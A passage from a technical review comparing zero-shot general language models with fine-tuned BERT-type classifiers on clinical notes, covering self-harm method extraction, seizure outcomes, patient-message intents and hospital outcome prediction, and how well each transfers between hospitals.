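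The second stage can also identify the main method of self-harm. A psychologist who had not seen the model's output recorded the method in 1,016 Royal Melbourne notes, and the model agreed in 95% of them, though it did much worse on rare methods. Once someone has checked its answers at Latrobe, the same step could help settle whether the region has more overdoses or its notes only describe them differently.

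### Seizure notes by specialists and other doctors

Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, made a similar comparison between groups of note authors within the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The models had to decide whether a patient with epilepsy had been free of seizures since the last visit or for the past year. The study compared a BERT-type model, fine-tuned on 700 notes written by epilepsy specialists, with Llama 2, a general model from 2023 that was given no labelled examples.

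| Notes written by | Test notes | Llama 2, zero-shot | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialists | 300 | 74% | 84% |
| Other neurologists | 100 | 76% | 67% |
| Other clinicians | 100 | 49% | 52% |

The trained model's score dropped 17 points on the other neurologists' notes, while the general model's did not drop. Both did badly on notes by other clinicians, which suggests those notes are hard for any model.

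Llama 2 reached 74% accuracy with the best of four prompts, which supplied the date of the note in a separate turn of a simulated conversation. Asking it to reason step by step gave 50%, worse than always choosing the most common answer. Ojemann and colleagues compared the prompts on the same 300 notes they report, so the 74% is slightly too high, but the 76% on the other neurologists' notes is not affected. Adding examples to the prompt didn't help. In a test of this, accuracy was 76% with no examples, 68% with three, 76% with five and 61% with eight.

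The BERT model was worse than Llama 2 when trained on 140 or fewer notes, and clearly better only with 420 or more. A hospital that could label only a hundred notes would have done better with Llama 2, even though it is an old model.

### Patient messages on two platforms

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*. They sorted messages that patients sent to a Chinese hospital's online service into eight kinds of request, such as renewing a prescription or interpreting a test report. They fine-tuned MacBERT, a small Chinese language model, on part of a set of 4,814 labelled messages and tested it unchanged on 497 messages from Haodf, a nationwide platform. They used two general models with seven billion parameters zero-shot.

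| Model | Weighted F1, first hospital | Weighted F1, Haodf | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT, fine-tuned | 0.680 | 0.582 | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.585 | 0.389 | −19.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-II (a medical model) | 0.595 | 0.390 | −20.5 |

(The abstract gives slightly different external scores, including 0.190 for HuatuoGPT-II, which is probably a misprint.)

A zero-shot model is not trained on the first hospital's messages, so unless the prompt happened to suit that hospital, the model's 20-point fall on Haodf means that Haodf's messages are harder to sort into the eight categories. Those categories came from clustering the first hospital's messages, and Haodf attracts more people who are consulting a doctor for the first time. Xu and colleagues instead conclude that zero-shot models are brittle when the data change. If Haodf's messages are harder, the trained model transferred rather well,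 since it lost only half as much as the zero-shot model. Training a classifier on Haodf messages would have settled the question, but the study did not do this.

The categories are also hard to convey in a prompt. Even the trained model often confused requests for rehabilitation advice with follow-up after a diagnosis. A model learns such boundaries better from thousands of labelled messages than from a one-line description.

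General models also do worse with patients' own words. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) presented the same medical facts to 12 models in a clinical voice and in two versions of a patient's voice. Accuracy was 64% for the clinical voice and 55% and 53% for the two patient versions. This matters less for triage notes and discharge summaries, which are clinical writing, but it means that general training favours some styles over others.

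### Facts in the note and later events

General models do much better at predicting labels for something the note reports, such as a broken bone, than for something that happens afterwards, such as a readmission. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 16 open models on 1,664 questions about patients' records, and the best answered about 95% correctly. In *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026), five open models extracted details of lung tumours from pathology text with F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.89 and no training, and matched a trained system on items such as the type of tumour. Llama, prompted with six examples, came within 1.5 points of the adapted BERT models on London's brain MRI reports.

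Predicting later events usually requires labelled data. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained the Lang1 family of models on 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health in New York and 627 billion tokens of web text. They fine-tuned the models on five tasks: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, a chronic illness score and insurance claim denial. The test notes were from 2024, later than all the training data.

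| Model | Training on NYU labels | Mean ROC AUC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70 billion | Yes (LoRA) | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Yes | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | No | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |

Before fine-tuning, Lang1 also scored near chance on these tasks, however many of the hospital's notes it had processed. Insurance denials and lengths of stay depend on local arrangements that the notes don't explain, so a model can learn how the notes relate to these outcomes only from labelled examples.

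The exception was predicting death in hospital, where DeepSeek R1 scored 0.942 without any labels, close to Lang1's 0.959. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death in a note closely match those described in the medical literature and case reports on the web.

When Lang1 was tested on predicting readmission at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the version fine-tuned on NYU's labels scored only 1.2 points of ROC AUC below one fine-tuned on the Boston hospital's own labels. The gap may be small partly because the Boston version had far fewer labelled notes to train on. Readmission also means much the same at every hospital, so the result may not extend to labels such as "self-harm", which depend on annotators' rules.

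Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about general models in *ClinicRealm*, using notes from Beth Israel Deaconess. For predicting death from the first 24 hours of notes, DeepSeek R1 had a ROC AUC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898, both without fine-tuning, compared with 0.880 for the best fine-tuned BERT-type model. For readmission, the best general model scored 0.876, far above DeepSeek R1's 0.60 to 0.71 on the four NYU tasks other than death.

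The results on death agree with Lang1's. The test set contained 200 patients, of whom 20 died, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.05 and the lead over the BERT-type model is weak evidence of better prediction. The readmission result is harder to accept. Zhu and colleagues counted patients who died within 30 days of discharge as readmitted, so part of the task was predicting death. Five clinicians also rated the accuracy of the model's reasoning at 2.8 out of 5 for readmission, against 4.3 for death in the same kind of note. The high score despite poor reasoning suggests that something other than the risk of readmission was easy to detect.

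Zero-shot models can mislabel even facts stated in the note if the labelling rules are detailed. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested models on marking and categorising medical terms. Without fine-tuning, the best of nine general models had an F1 of 0.34. Two additional models, including gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of the model in the self-harm system, scored 0.30 or less. Two fine-tuned BERT models reached 0.84, but every general model with at least 13 billion parameters beat both of them after fine-tuning on the same task. The general models evidently had the knowledge but needed examples to learn the categories.

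Fine-tuning brings back the problem of overfitting to one hospital. The Cleveland model for heart MRI reports and the Bern model in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* were large language models, each trained on one centre's labels, and both lost accuracy elsewhere. The self-harm system uses one centre's labels to train only a small last stage, which a hospital can inspect and recalibrate.

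### Tests of newer models

Most of the published evidence concerns models that have since been replaced. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies, none later than the third quarter of 2024. It counts BERT as a large language model, and only 17 of the studies relied on prompting. Its finding that large language models beat older methods is therefore weak evidence of how well a current one works when prompted.

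The most recent comparison, *CliniCARE-Bench* (August 2026), tested 16 models on questions about patients' records, with four possible answers: "yes", "no", lacking evidence or ambiguous. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score over the four answers, 0.70, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.69. Most models did worst on the ambiguous cases. The task required open-ended reasoning over whole records, which is harder than labelling a triage note. Stronger models have appeared since.

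Neither source tests transfer between hospitals. Only one of the studies reviewed in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, which covers work on breast cancer pathology reports, had validated its model at another institution. Running a late-2026 model with one fixed prompt at two hospitals, alongside a classifier trained at each, would show whether the zero-shot stages in Melbourne had low precision because of the limits of gpt-oss-20b or because the annotators' rules are hard to describe in a prompt.
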